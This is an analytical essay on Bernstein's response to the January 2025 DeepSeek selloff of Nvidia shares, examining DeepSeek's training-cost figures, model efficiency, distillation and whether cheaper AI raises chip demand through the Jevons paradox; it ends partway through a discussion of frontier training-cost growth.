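# Stacy Rasgon and Bernstein's response to the DeepSeek selloff of January 2025

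## What happened on 27 January 2025, and what did Bernstein say?

On Monday 27 January 2025 Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips behind modern artificial intelligence, lost $589 billion of market value, more than any company had ever lost in one day. Most investors and reporters attributed the fall to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose new models rivalled the best American ones and, by DeepSeek's own figures, had cost very little to train. The same day Stacy Rasgon, who follows chip companies for the research firm Bernstein, sent clients a note on DeepSeek ("the Bernstein note"). Rasgon argued that people had misread the cost figure and that cheaper AI would raise the demand for computing power.

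Rasgon has covered American semiconductor companies and chip equipment makers at Bernstein since April 2008. According to the industry association SEMI, Rasgon previously consulted for chip companies at McKinsey, did research at IBM and earned a doctorate in chemical engineering from MIT. Rasgon is a "sell-side" analyst, meaning that Bernstein sells research and trading services to asset managers, who do the investing. Bernstein defines an "Outperform" rating as a forecast that a share will beat its market index, the S&P 500 for American companies, by more than 15 percentage points in the year ahead. Regulators treat the rating as a "Buy". In April 2022, 55.5% of Bernstein's ratings were Outperform and 7.3% were "Underperform". Rasgon rated Nvidia Outperform before the fall, and so was defending an existing recommendation as well as an analysis in the note.

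### What Nvidia sells, and to whom

Nvidia's main product is the GPU (graphics processing unit), a chip that does many simple calculations at once. AI companies need GPUs both to train models and to run them. Training involves running a cluster of these chips for weeks or months over vast amounts of text and code, according to CTV News' *China’s DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. This computation gradually adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Running the finished model to answer users is called inference. A company pays for a training run once, but its inference costs grow with every question users ask.

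A few hyperscalers, the largest operators of data centers, do most of the buying, chiefly Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. *DeepSeek AI is next year’s nightmare for Nvidia, today*, by the financial journalist Luke Kawa, described how much optimism about these customers Nvidia's share price already reflected. Analysts expected Nvidia's earnings to grow about 140% in the current year and more than 50% in the next. The next-largest S&P 500 company with expected growth of at least 30% for 2026 was Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), the 48th largest in the index. Microsoft and Meta alone might spend about $150 billion in 2025 on capital expenditure, meaning long-lived assets, here mostly data centers and chips. Nvidia's valuation of roughly $3.5 trillion reflected forecasts like these, so slower growth in its customers' spending would be enough to make its shares fall a long way.

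### The fall and the rebound

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a general language model, in December 2024. The company reported that training it cost about $5.6 million and used a cluster of 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 GPU made for China to comply with American export rules. People who follow AI took notice, but the markets hardly moved. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a "reasoning" model built on V3 that works through a problem at length before it answers. R1 competed with OpenAI's o1.

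The alarm came the following weekend, when more than a million people downloaded DeepSeek's app. By Monday, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, it had overtaken ChatGPT on the iPhone. Twitter users posted more and more about the $5 million model that matched OpenAI. Nvidia's shares opened more than 12% down on Monday and kept falling.

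The closing figures below come mostly from Seana Smith's *Don’t Jump Off The Nvidia Bandwagon Just Yet*, written for Yahoo Finance that day and reposted on Flickr, and McKenna's (2025) *DeepSeek caused a massive Nvidia and tech selloff*. McKenna puts Nvidia's loss slightly higher, at $593 billion. The moves for AMD and for TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, come from journalist Timothy B. Lee's *I don’t believe DeepSeek crashed Nvidia’s stock*, published in Understanding AI.

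| | Change on 27 January 2025 |
|---|---|
| **Chip companies** | |
| Nvidia | −16.9% |
| Broadcom | about −17% |
| TSMC | −12% |
| AMD | −6% |
| **Large buyers of chips** | |
| Alphabet | −4% |
| Microsoft | −2% |
| Amazon | +0.3% |
| Meta | +1.9% |
| **Indices** | |
| SOX (semiconductors) | more than −9% |
| Nasdaq | −3% |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% |
| Dow Jones | +0.65% |

The semiconductor index had its largest one-day fall since 2020. Nvidia rose almost 9% on Tuesday, to about $129, according to *Nvidia Leads AI Stock Rebound, but Don't Buy Yet* (Duprey, 2025). The stock was still about 10% below Friday's close, and the semiconductor index had barely recovered by Tuesday afternoon.

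Investors sold because they believed DeepSeek had trained a model close to the best in the world for a few million dollars, on chips that were not Nvidia's best. They reasoned that other companies could do the same, and would need fewer or cheaper GPUs for any given result. The hyperscalers would then trim their capital expenditure, and Nvidia's profits would fall short of forecasts. Vey-Sern Ling, a managing director at the bank Union Bancaire Privée, told Fortune in *DeepSeek shakes up stocks as traders fear for U.S. tech leadership* (2025) that cheap, powerful models could derail the investment case for the whole AI supply chain, because it depended on spending by so few companies. Edison Lee, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, wrote that technology companies might keep buying computing power to improve their models faster, or might turn to efficiency and returns, in which case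 demand for computing would drop from 2026.

### Did DeepSeek cause it?

Timothy B. Lee did not think DeepSeek had caused the selloff. DeepSeek had trained its models on Nvidia chips, so its success was not obviously bad news for Nvidia. Lee also asked why Wall Street had waited a week to react to R1 if the model was such a threat. Later that Monday, Donald Trump announced plans for tariffs on chips made in Taiwan, and Lee suggested that someone might have tipped off traders beforehand. Nvidia and TSMC did not fall again after the announcement, as one would expect if the market had already priced in the news. Lee said he had no proof of this theory.

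The week's delay is the stronger of the two objections, and the delay was really longer than a week, since DeepSeek had published V3's training cost in December. But few Western investors had heard of DeepSeek before that January, and the rush to the app over the weekend fairly explains why they all started thinking about it at once. The point about whose chips DeepSeek used is weaker because it only addresses a fear that AI companies would switch to another supplier. Investors were instead afraid that those companies would buy less from Nvidia, or would make do with older chips, as one of Lee's readers replied under the article.

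The pattern of gains and losses also fits the usual account better than it fits tariffs. A tariff on Taiwanese chips would raise costs for Meta and Amazon, which buy them by the hundred thousand, yet both stocks ended the day higher. Power producers such as Vistra and Constellation Energy also sold off, as Insurance Journal noted a year later. They import few if any chips, but investors had bought their shares expecting new data centers to need a lot of electricity. On Tuesday, with the tariff plan now public, Nvidia rose. Rumors about tariffs may still have deepened Monday's fall, particularly at TSMC, but judging by that day's prices, the main cause was fear of lower AI spending, set off by DeepSeek. Nvidia seems to have seen it the same way. Its statement that Monday, quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Dismisses China AI Threat, Says DeepSeek Still Needs Its Chips*, was about DeepSeek and stressed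 that inference takes large numbers of Nvidia GPUs.

### The Bernstein note

The note went to Bernstein's clients, and the public has seen it only second-hand. The fullest text is a long extract in Langer's *Finanshus* (2025), an article published on 28 January in the Danish business weekly *Økonomisk Ugebrev*. Langer took it from the financial blog ZeroHedge, which had mixed its own comments with Rasgon's sentences. Parts of the extract can be checked against other outlets. MacroBusiness' *Deepseek. Don’t panic!* (2025) reprints two of the paragraphs almost word for word and credits them to Bernstein alone, but without the scornful "Of course not" that follows the opening question in the Danish extract. A syndicated report, NDTV's *DeepSeek "Fantastic" But Not Miracle, Not Built In $5 Million*, quotes the headline claims with a "we believe" and a "we don't think" that ZeroHedge dropped.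 Rasgon's original therefore seems to have been a little milder than the version that circulated.

Rasgon had spent much of the weekend reading DeepSeek's technical papers and described the note as first thoughts. It opened, as Barchart reported that Monday, with a question and a reply: "Is DeepSeek doomsday for AI buildouts? We don't think so." Three claims followed:

1. The story that DeepSeek had recreated OpenAI's work for $5 million was wrong.
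2. DeepSeek's models were excellent, but no miracle.
3. The alarm that spread on Twitter that weekend went too far.

Rasgon objected that the $5 million cost figure covered only the computing time for V3's training and left out the earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek had given no figure for the extra work of turning V3 into R1, the model that was causing most of the alarm.

Rasgon thought highly of DeepSeek's models. V3 matched or beat other large models on many tests of language, coding and mathematics, and its main training phase took about 9% of the computing that Meta needed for the largest of its Llama models. R1 was roughly level with o1. Rasgon withheld the word "miracle" because V3 is a mixture of experts, a design that saves computing by using only some of the model's parameters on each piece of text (37 billion out of 671 billion in V3). Bernstein's survey found that such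 models are typically three to seven times more efficient than conventional models of similar size and performance. V3 was more than ten times more efficient, and Rasgon credited the difference to DeepSeek's other refinements, such as calculating with less precise numbers. V3 was therefore well outside the usual range even on Rasgon's own comparison, so it was something new, even if "not a miracle" is a fair description.

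Rasgon gave three reasons for the panic, only one of which was a mistake by the public. This was the belief that China had duplicated OpenAI for $5 million, which was "categorically false", according to the extract's account of Bernstein's view. Another reason was distillation, a way of passing a large model's abilities on to small ones. DeepSeek had used R1 to generate training data for a set of much smaller open models, the smallest with 1.5 billion parameters, and the results compared well with OpenAI's o1-mini. Rasgon found this interesting and did not dispute it. The remaining reason was price. DeepSeek charged 20 to 40 times less than OpenAI did for equivalent models. Rasgon accepted this as true but added that nobody outside DeepSeek knew its economics. The note left open whether the low price reflected low costs or a willingness to lose money to gain users.

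Rasgon argued for calm because he expected demand for computing to hold up. Even if DeepSeek had cut the cost of reaching a given level of performance tenfold, he wrote, the cost of developing models was already rising by about that much every year. He argued that this could not go on forever, so AI needed such savings to keep improving. He thought any computing capacity they freed would probably be put to new uses, and cited the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently raises its total consumption. Bernstein kept its Outperform ratings on Nvidia and Broadcom.

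The Danish extract then discusses Meta's increased budget, the Stargate data center project and a Chinese spending plan, and ends by predicting that the world will still need a lot of chips. The extract does not attribute any of this to Bernstein, and it may well be ZeroHedge's conclusion, though readers have good reason to take it for Bernstein's.

Rasgon did say something close to it in person. On the Monday, Rasgon told Smith at Yahoo Finance that the development was not "doomsday for AI infrastructure". Rasgon said AI's need for computing was nowhere near its ceiling, and that if a better method freed capacity, "it likely gets absorbed". Spending was still accelerating, and Rasgon saw no reason DeepSeek had to stop that.

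Plenty of other analysts were telling clients to hold on or buy. TipRanks' *Street sees golden buying opportunity in tech amid DeepSeek selloff* collected brokers' notes from that morning. The headline's phrase came from Wedbush, Cantor Fitzgerald thought V3 was "actually very bullish" for Nvidia, and Citi kept its Buy rating and doubted that DeepSeek had managed without advanced GPUs. Rasgon's conclusion was common on the sell side that day. Bernstein's note stood out more for its argument, which started from DeepSeek's papers and conceded much of what had frightened people.

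On Tuesday Bernstein published separate research on software companies, summarised in *Deepseek buzz benefits software vendors, Bernstein notes* (2025). Here Bernstein also expected lower prices to increase the use of AI. But it thought the companies whose software runs on the data centers were the most certain to gain, and considered it debatable whether the suppliers of computing capacity would gain overall.

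## Was the $5.6 million figure misleading?

DeepSeek arrived at $5.6 million by counting the GPU-hours in V3's final training run and multiplying by an assumed rental price. A GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour, and the final training run is the computation that produces the released model, without the research before it. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives this breakdown:

| Phase | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
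|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Context extension | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens. Each trillion took about 180,000 GPU-hours, or 3.7 days on the cluster of 2,048 H800s, so pre-training lasted about 55 days. Context extension then trained the model to handle longer texts, and post-training taught it to answer the way users want.

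Directly after the total, DeepSeek wrote that these costs "include only the official training of DeepSeek-V3" and exclude "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or change one component to see how much it contributes.) A reader of that sentence would know that $5.6 million was not the cost of developing V3, let alone of recreating OpenAI. DeepSeek was proud of the number and drew attention to it more than once, but the people who misled the public were those who repeated it that January without the qualification.

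### Bernstein's objections

In its note, Bernstein raised three objections to the $5.6 million figure, some better than others: the rental price was an assumption, the figure left out the cost of research, and it was for V3, while R1 was causing the alarm.

The assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour hardly affects whether the figure was misleading. Bernstein called the assumption "fine" and only pointed out that DeepSeek had not really rented its chips. William Press (2025), in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, assumed that a GPU costs about $10,000 a year, mostly for the purchase, and that operating it might add 50% to 100%. That comes to $1.70 to $2.30 an hour, so $2 is reasonable. Even at twice the price, V3's run would have cost only $11 million. Owning the chips instead of renting them does limit who can attempt such a run, because the owner needs the money up front.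 In January 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that 50,000 chips of this generation cost around $1 billion. At that rate DeepSeek's training cluster would have cost about $40 million to buy.

The research left out of the figure is a much bigger expense. In *DeepSeek Debates*, published by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper GPUs, a generation that includes the H100, the H800 and the H20, another version made for China. They estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion and that operating them cost $944 million. The cluster that trained V3 would be only 4% of those GPUs. Much of the rest would have been used for research such as developing multi-head latent attention, a technique that greatly reduces the memory a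 model needs while answering. According to Patel and colleagues, this took a team several months.

Amodei repeated SemiAnalysis's estimate of 50,000 Hopper chips but said he could not be certain it was true. The estimate included about 10,000 H100s, which American export rules had barred from China. In a Reuters report carried by CTV News, American officials said DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s, while Nvidia said it had used lawfully acquired H800s instead. Patel and colleagues also wrote that High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded DeepSeek, had bought 10,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in 2021. DeepSeek acknowledged for the first time in September 2025 that it owned A100s, which supports part of this claim, but it did not say how many. A100s are not Hopper chips, so the acknowledgment does little to confirm or refute the 50,000 figure.

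The $1.6 billion covers much more than V3. High-Flyer and DeepSeek shared the GPUs and also used them for trading, serving users and other models, and servers last for years. The cost of developing V3 must be well below $1.6 billion but well above $5.6 million, which covers only the final run. I doubt anyone outside DeepSeek could narrow that range much.

DeepSeek gave no figure for the extra resources used to turn V3 into R1, and Bernstein presumed in its note that they were "substantial as well". Patel and colleagues argued that DeepSeek had withheld the figure because it would reveal more GPUs than the company's account suggested.

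DeepSeek disclosed R1's training cost in September 2025, in the supplement to its *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct answers. That took 198 hours on 512 H800s, or about 101,000 GPU-hours. Training R1 took another 80 hours on the same chips (41,000 GPU-hours), and preparing some of its training data took 5,000 more GPU-hours. The total is 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, about 5% of the figure for V3.

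Press reports made the $294,000 figure for training R1 hard to follow. CTV News and TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* both mentioned only the 80 hours on 512 chips, which would have cost about $82,000. Most of the remaining cost was for R1-Zero.

Adding R1 therefore raises the total cost from $5.6 million to $5.9 million. Bernstein was right that people had applied V3's figure to the wrong model, but correcting this barely changes the figure. Others had guessed better at the time. Amodei thought that producing R1 from V3 was "probably very cheap". *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimated the cost at about $1 million, based on the number and length of the answers the model had to generate during training. Epoch AI had to guess the number of answers per training step and used 65,536, while the Nature paper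 by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) gives 512. The estimate was still within a factor of four, presumably because DeepSeek's chips worked much less efficiently in this phase than Epoch AI had assumed.

"Substantial" is the wrong word for the training run but may be right for the whole project. Bernstein's note referred to the resources needed to develop R1, which could include experiments as well as the final run. DeepSeek tried out its methods on a smaller, 30-billion-parameter model using the A100s, and the $294,000 does not cover that work.

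### Was V3's efficiency a surprise?

Bernstein thought V3 was very efficient, but not surprisingly so for a mixture of experts. A conventional "dense" model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture of experts splits much of the model into many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to the few that score highest for it. Most of V3's layers have 257 experts, according to Epoch AI. One processes every token, and the router picks 8 of the other 256 for each token, so only 5.5% of V3's parameters are active on any one token. The model can store as much as a very large network while needing about as much calculation as a fairly small one.

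All 671 billion parameters still have to sit in memory, though, and the experts are spread over many GPUs, so the chips spend a lot of time passing data to each other. Epoch AI calculated that DeepSeek got only about 23% of its chips' theoretical speed in pre-training, despite extensive engineering. On this view, V3's cost was surprisingly high.

Bernstein compared V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model and the largest of Meta's Llama models. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta trained it for 30.84 million GPU-hours. V3's pre-training took 2.66 million, or 8.6% of that, which matches Bernstein's "about 9%".

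An independent check uses the standard rule of thumb that training takes roughly six calculations per active parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how the parameters should change. Llama was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, according to Glenn Lockwood's *Llama 3.1*.

- V3: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations
- Llama 3.1 405B: 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations

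The ratio is 11.5, almost exactly the ratio in GPU-hours. Nearly all of the saving over Llama therefore comes from the small number of active parameters. Bernstein credited part of the saving to less precise numbers, which do let a chip calculate faster, but DeepSeek got no more useful calculation out of a GPU-hour than Meta did. Most likely the faster arithmetic roughly made up for the time lost in moving data between experts.

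But this only explains why V3 was cheap to train. It is easy to build a model with few active parameters, but hard to make one as good as Llama 405B. Epoch AI points out that Llama 3 70B, a smaller dense model, took about twice as much computation to train as V3 and did significantly worse on benchmarks. It attributes V3's advantage to better architecture and perhaps better data.

According to Bernstein's survey, a mixture of experts usually reduces training computation three- to sevenfold. Sanderson and colleagues give two examples that roughly agree. The Switch Transformer, an early mixture of experts, trained about seven times faster than a dense model with the same amount of calculation per token. DeepSeek's earlier 16-billion-parameter model matched the dense Llama 2 7B with 40% of the computation, a 2.5-fold saving. Sanderson and colleagues estimate V3's gain over Llama 405B at about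 11 times, but they consider that comparison less reliable because the two companies used different GPUs and many other methods differed. So Bernstein had the usual range about right, and V3 was above it. A large saving was unsurprising for such a design, but I think a saving this large at this quality was more surprising than Bernstein allowed in its note.

Some people doubted DeepSeek's numbers altogether. Anyone can verify the model's size because DeepSeek published the model, but as Amodei notes, outsiders cannot verify the number of training tokens. Epoch AI found the reported 14.8 trillion tokens in line with other models of this scale and saw no evidence that DeepSeek had underreported its costs. If anything, the reported GPU-hours were high for a model of this design.

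Press reached a similar conclusion with general formulas for how training cost grows with a model's dimensions. Press estimated that V3 took 2.9 × 10²⁴ calculations, or about 2.5 million GPU-hours, at a cost of $2.9 million. The hours are close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported, and the dollar figure is lower mainly because Press used a lower price per hour. Press concluded that V3 fits the known scaling laws, the regular relations between computation, data and model performance. The close match in hours is weaker evidence than it appears, because two of Press's assumptions push the estimate in opposite directions. Press counts a multiplication and an addition together as one calculation where the rule of thumb counts two, which lowers the estimate. Press also assumes that most of the training used passages of 32,000 tokens, a length DeepSeek introduced only after pre-training, which raises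 it. The estimate therefore supports only the rough size of DeepSeek's reported hours.

### Comparing like with like

Bernstein complained that DeepSeek's figure left out research, but the training costs that people quote for American models often do too. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train". Patel and colleagues remark that Anthropic would not have needed to raise billions if that had been its only expense. Meta's figure of 30.84 million GPU-hours also covers only training, and would come to about $62 million at DeepSeek's rate of $2 per GPU-hour. Journalists most often compare DeepSeek's figure with one from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, but it is less clear what his includes. He said in 2023 that training OpenAI's foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million, but gave no details, according to TechSpot.

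It is fair to compare final training runs, and V3's cost $5.6 million against $62 million for Llama's. The unfair comparison was between DeepSeek's final run and the total budgets of American companies, and Bernstein was right to reject the story based on it. But an investor who understood the figure correctly could still reasonably have worried that DeepSeek had trained an excellent model for about a tenth of what Meta had spent on Llama's final run.

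Amodei replied that a saving of this size was normal. His essay says developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computation. In 2020 his team estimated the gain from better algorithms at about 1.68 times a year, and by 2025 he guessed that costs were falling about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before he wrote the essay, so a new model of equal quality should have cost three to four times less by then. Amodei thought V3 was about a factor of two behind Sonnet on the scaling curve, so a model of V3's standard should need only half the computation. Combining the two reductions, he called a model that costs eight times less "totally normal".

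Eight times $5.6 million is about $45 million, so V3 would have beaten the trend in training costs only if Sonnet had cost more than that. Amodei would not give Sonnet's exact cost, but judged V3 "on-trend at best and probably not even that". He wrote that the new development was a Chinese company being the first to show the expected saving.

Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and wrote the essay to defend export controls on chips. The fourfold rate and the factor of two are both his guesses. The answer also depends heavily on the model chosen for comparison. Meta released Llama 3.1 only five months before V3. At a fourfold annual fall, costs would drop by less than half in that time, but V3's were more than 90% lower than Llama 3.1's.

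Both comparisons can be right. V3 was a big jump over the best openly published models, though Lockwood notes that Meta deliberately avoided a mixture of experts and so passed up the largest saving available. But V3 may have been nothing special compared with the unpublished methods of the leading American companies. Epoch AI's best guess was that DeepSeek was still about six months behind those companies in software efficiency.

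The extract in Langer contains a similar argument, apparently Bernstein's, that the other top labs must at least have considered the same methods and may already have been using them. Patel and colleagues only partly agree. They write that leading American labs had been training with low-precision numbers for some time, but they also credit DeepSeek with innovations that those labs had not yet managed, and they expected the labs to copy these innovations almost immediately.

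### Distillation

The reason for the panic that Bernstein called "interesting" was distillation, the training of small models on R1's output. DeepSeek had R1 write out its reasoning step by step and collected about 800,000 examples, roughly 600,000 of them reasoning problems. It used them to train six existing open models from the Llama and Qwen families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. These models learned to reason without their own reinforcement learning.

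Bernstein said only that the results showed the approach could work. Patel and colleagues, who also thought this might be the most interesting part of the R1 paper, said it mattered because R1 was open, so anyone could now use its output to make their own reasoning models. Training a small model on a set of finished answers doesn't require a large cluster or a team that few companies have, as a $5.6 million training run still does. If abilities spread this easily, a company that pays for an expensive model may not keep its advantage for long. That is a more serious worry for OpenAI than the cost of V3, and it bears on the question Bernstein left open about the future of proprietary models.

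Distillation also makes any single cost figure harder to interpret, because the cost of training a student model leaves out the cost of training its teacher. V3 is itself an example, since DeepSeek distilled reasoning skills into it from an early R1-series model during post-training. The 5,000 GPU-hours listed for post-training in the cost table are unlikely to include that teacher's training, given that R1-Zero later took 101,000.

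Patel and colleagues believed that DeepSeek had also trained on data from OpenAI's models. In the supplement to the Nature paper, DeepSeek's researchers wrote that they pre-trained V3 only on ordinary web pages and e-books and had not deliberately included OpenAI's output. But they acknowledged that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3 may have learned from them indirectly. If it did, V3 benefited from OpenAI's spending, which a count of DeepSeek's own GPU-hours would not show.

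## Does cheaper AI raise or lower the demand for chips?

Bernstein's note gave three separate reasons to doubt that cheaper AI would cut the demand for chips. People often run them together:

- Users will absorb any computing capacity that better methods free up. This is the Jevons paradox.
- A tenfold saving only offsets one year's growth in the cost of frontier models, the most capable models of their time.
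- The leading labs probably knew DeepSeek's techniques already, which would mean that their spending plans had allowed for them.

Only the Jevons paradox gives a reason for chip demand to rise. If the labs had already counted on the savings, DeepSeek's success should not change demand. If the growth in model costs offsets the savings, spending on training stalls for a while and then grows again.

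### The Jevons paradox

In 1865 the British economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would not reduce Britain's coal use. In a passage reprinted in Blockworks' *Friday paradoxical charts*, he called it "a confusion of ideas" to think that economical use of fuel meant using less of it, and wrote, "The very contrary is the truth." *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (Hull and Sattath, 2026) describes two opposing effects. A more efficient engine burns less coal per unit of output, but it also makes the output cheaper, so people buy more cloth and transport, and more engines run. Coal use rises only if output grows enough to outweigh the saving per unit.

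That depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, the percentage by which use grows when the price falls by one percent. Suppose a new method lets each chip produce k times as many answers, and the price of an answer also falls k-fold. If e is constant, users will want kᵉ times as many answers. Each answer takes 1/k as much chip time as before, so the demand for chips changes by a factor of kᵉ/k, or kᵉ⁻¹. For a tenfold gain (k = 10):

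| Elasticity (e) | Answers, compared with before | Chips, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 0.32 times |
| 1 | 10 times | the same |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 3.2 times |

The paradox therefore holds only if e is above 1, which economists call elastic demand. If e is below 1, people still use more AI, but chip demand falls.

Bernstein's analysts called themselves "firm believers in the Jevons paradox", according to the extract in Langer, but gave no estimate of e. They supported their view by saying that AI was nowhere near the limit of its need for computing. Unmet need shows that use will grow when prices fall, but not that it will grow more than tenfold when prices fall tenfold.

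Many others cited the Jevons paradox that day. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, posted "Jevons paradox strikes again!" The investment bank Cantor Fitzgerald, quoted by Wccftech, thought the paradox would "almost certainly" increase the industry's demand for computing.

### How elastic is the demand for AI?

The most similar older market is cloud computing, where companies rent computers instead of buying them. Hull and Sattath collected the published elasticity estimates for it. One study estimated the elasticity at 1.2 for Amazon's early cloud service in 2013, but of two recent studies, one found 0.63 to 0.94 and the other about 0.5. With a tenfold gain in efficiency, an elasticity of 1.2 would raise chip demand by about 60%, while 0.5 would cut it by about two-thirds.

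For AI itself, the most careful estimate comes from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. Several companies host the same open model at different prices, so the researchers could hold quality fixed by comparing sellers of one model on the same day. They found an elasticity of 1.11, with a standard error of 0.22.

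This elasticity mostly measures how customers switch between sellers, though it looks just high enough for the paradox. A developer who moves to a cheaper host adds to that host's sales without adding to the total. OpenRouter's software also steers traffic toward cheap hosts. Demirer and colleagues concluded that the elasticity of the whole market must be substantially smaller, and that their results count against the paradox in the short run.

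The same pattern appeared in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI discounted two of its GPT-5.6 models for under three weeks. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use of the two models on its marketplace rose 5.6-fold and 13.8-fold. Most of the market share OpenAI gained came from other labs. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, likewise found demand inelastic overall, though very low prices led people to use some models for far more tasks.

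Demirer and colleagues left open whether the long run is different. It could be, because firms take time to decide what to use AI for. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, describe how demand could become elastic. When tokens get cheaper, customers buy more of the finished service, and developers also redesign it to use more tokens per task, for instance by having the model plan, call other software and check its work. These responses add together, so if customers respond with an elasticity of 0.6, the redesign has to contribute more than 0.4 for total spending on computing to rise. Zhang and Zhang built their simulation on the same assumptions, so it doesn't measure how strong the effect is in practice.

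Fortune (2026) reported an analysis by the consultancy Bain, which found that token costs halved in the year to December 2025 while the number of tokens used grew by 450%. Bain's analysts attributed this growth largely to companies upgrading to better models and to agents using more tokens per query. If the lower price had caused all of the growth, e would be about 2.5, but better models would have attracted some of that use at the old price.

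Much of the cloud's growth in the 2010s probably had causes other than falling costs, such as companies giving up their own server rooms. According to Blockworks, cloud costs fell by as much as 25% a year in that decade while providers' revenue rose by as much as 70%. Attributing all of that growth to lower costs would imply an elasticity of about 2.8, more than double the 1.2 estimated for 2013.

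Rasgon also relied on long-run evidence. He told CNBC in March 2025 that cost reduction "drives demand" and had done so in semiconductors for "five or six decades", as reported in Invezz's *Has DeepSeek really lowered compute demand in 2025?* (2025). The chip industry has grown enormously as computing became vastly cheaper, so it is quite believable that demand is elastic over decades. But an investor in January 2025 needed to know what demand would do over the next year or two. Blockworks gave the example of Cisco, which sold the equipment for the early internet. Cisco's shareholders lost money when the dotcom bubble burst, even though people went on to use the internet far more.

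### DeepSeek's prices

Efficiency can raise demand only if the savings reach users. DeepSeek passed them on, charging 20 to 40 times less than OpenAI for equivalent models by Bernstein's count. The Kent Clark Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons* adds that DeepSeek's planned price for V3 was less than a tenth of what Anthropic charged for Claude. Kahn (2025), in *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout*, argued that the cost of running AI, especially reasoning models, had kept large organizations from finding profitable uses for it. At R1's price, they could afford to use it in many more processes.

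Prices may not fall by the same factor as computing, though. If the price falls m-fold while the computing per answer falls k-fold, chip demand is multiplied by mᵉ/k. Suppose sellers need ten times less computing but cut prices only fivefold and keep the rest as profit. Demand for chips then grows only if the elasticity e is above 1.43. If they instead cut prices thirtyfold, in the middle of Bernstein's range, an elasticity above 0.68 is enough. A price war is therefore better for Nvidia than an equal fall in price that comes only from efficiency, at least while somebody is willing to fund it.

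DeepSeek may have been selling at a loss, but R1 was open, so competition among other companies hosting it could keep its price low without a subsidy from DeepSeek. Prices had been falling quickly anyway. Epoch AI found that the price per token at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025.

### Why reasoning models use more computing

A language model writes one token at a time. R1 does two calculations for each of its 37 billion active parameters, or about 74 billion per token. A 300-token reply takes about 22 trillion calculations. If the model first writes 30,000 tokens of reasoning, the same reply takes about a hundred times as many.

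Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told CNBC in March 2025 that investors had drawn the exact opposite of the right conclusion from R1. In the interview, which NBC Miami covered in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang on why DeepSeek's new model*, he put the computing needs of a reasoning model at a hundred times those of an ordinary one. He also predicted that the world would spend a trillion dollars a year on computing equipment by the end of the decade, and called Nvidia's opportunity within that "quite large". Because Nvidia sells AI chips, Huang had a strong incentive to give high figures.

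A hundredfold increase is plausible for hard problems, but the increase is much smaller for questions that need little thought. More importantly, Huang was comparing reasoning models with ordinary ones. OpenAI's o1 reasoned at length before R1 appeared, so a company that switched from o1 to R1 had no reason to expect a hundredfold increase. R1 raised demand to the extent that it brought reasoning to people who had been using ordinary chatbots, which its low price and open release made likely.

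Getting answers faster also takes more chips. Kahn gave the example of a hard math question that a laptop might answer in an hour and a data center in seconds. Businesses usually can't wait an hour, and only the small distilled versions of R1 would fit on a laptop.

### Does the growth in model costs offset the saving?

Bernstein's argument about rising model costs does not depend on elastic demand from users, because it concerns what labs spend on developing models. If the cost of a frontier model grows g-fold a year, that growth cancels a k-fold saving in ln k / ln g years. With Bernstein's figure of tenfold for both, this takes one year.

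Published estimates of the growth are much lower:

| Estimate | Growth per year | Years that a tenfold saving offsets |
|---|---|---|
| Bernstein: model costs | about 10-fold | 1 |
| Epoch AI: computing used in training | 5-fold | 1.4 |
| Epoch AI: cost of training | 3.5-fold | 1.8 |
| Cottier and colleagues: cost of training | 2.4-fold (95% interval 2.0 to 3.1) | 2.6 (2.0 to 3.3) |

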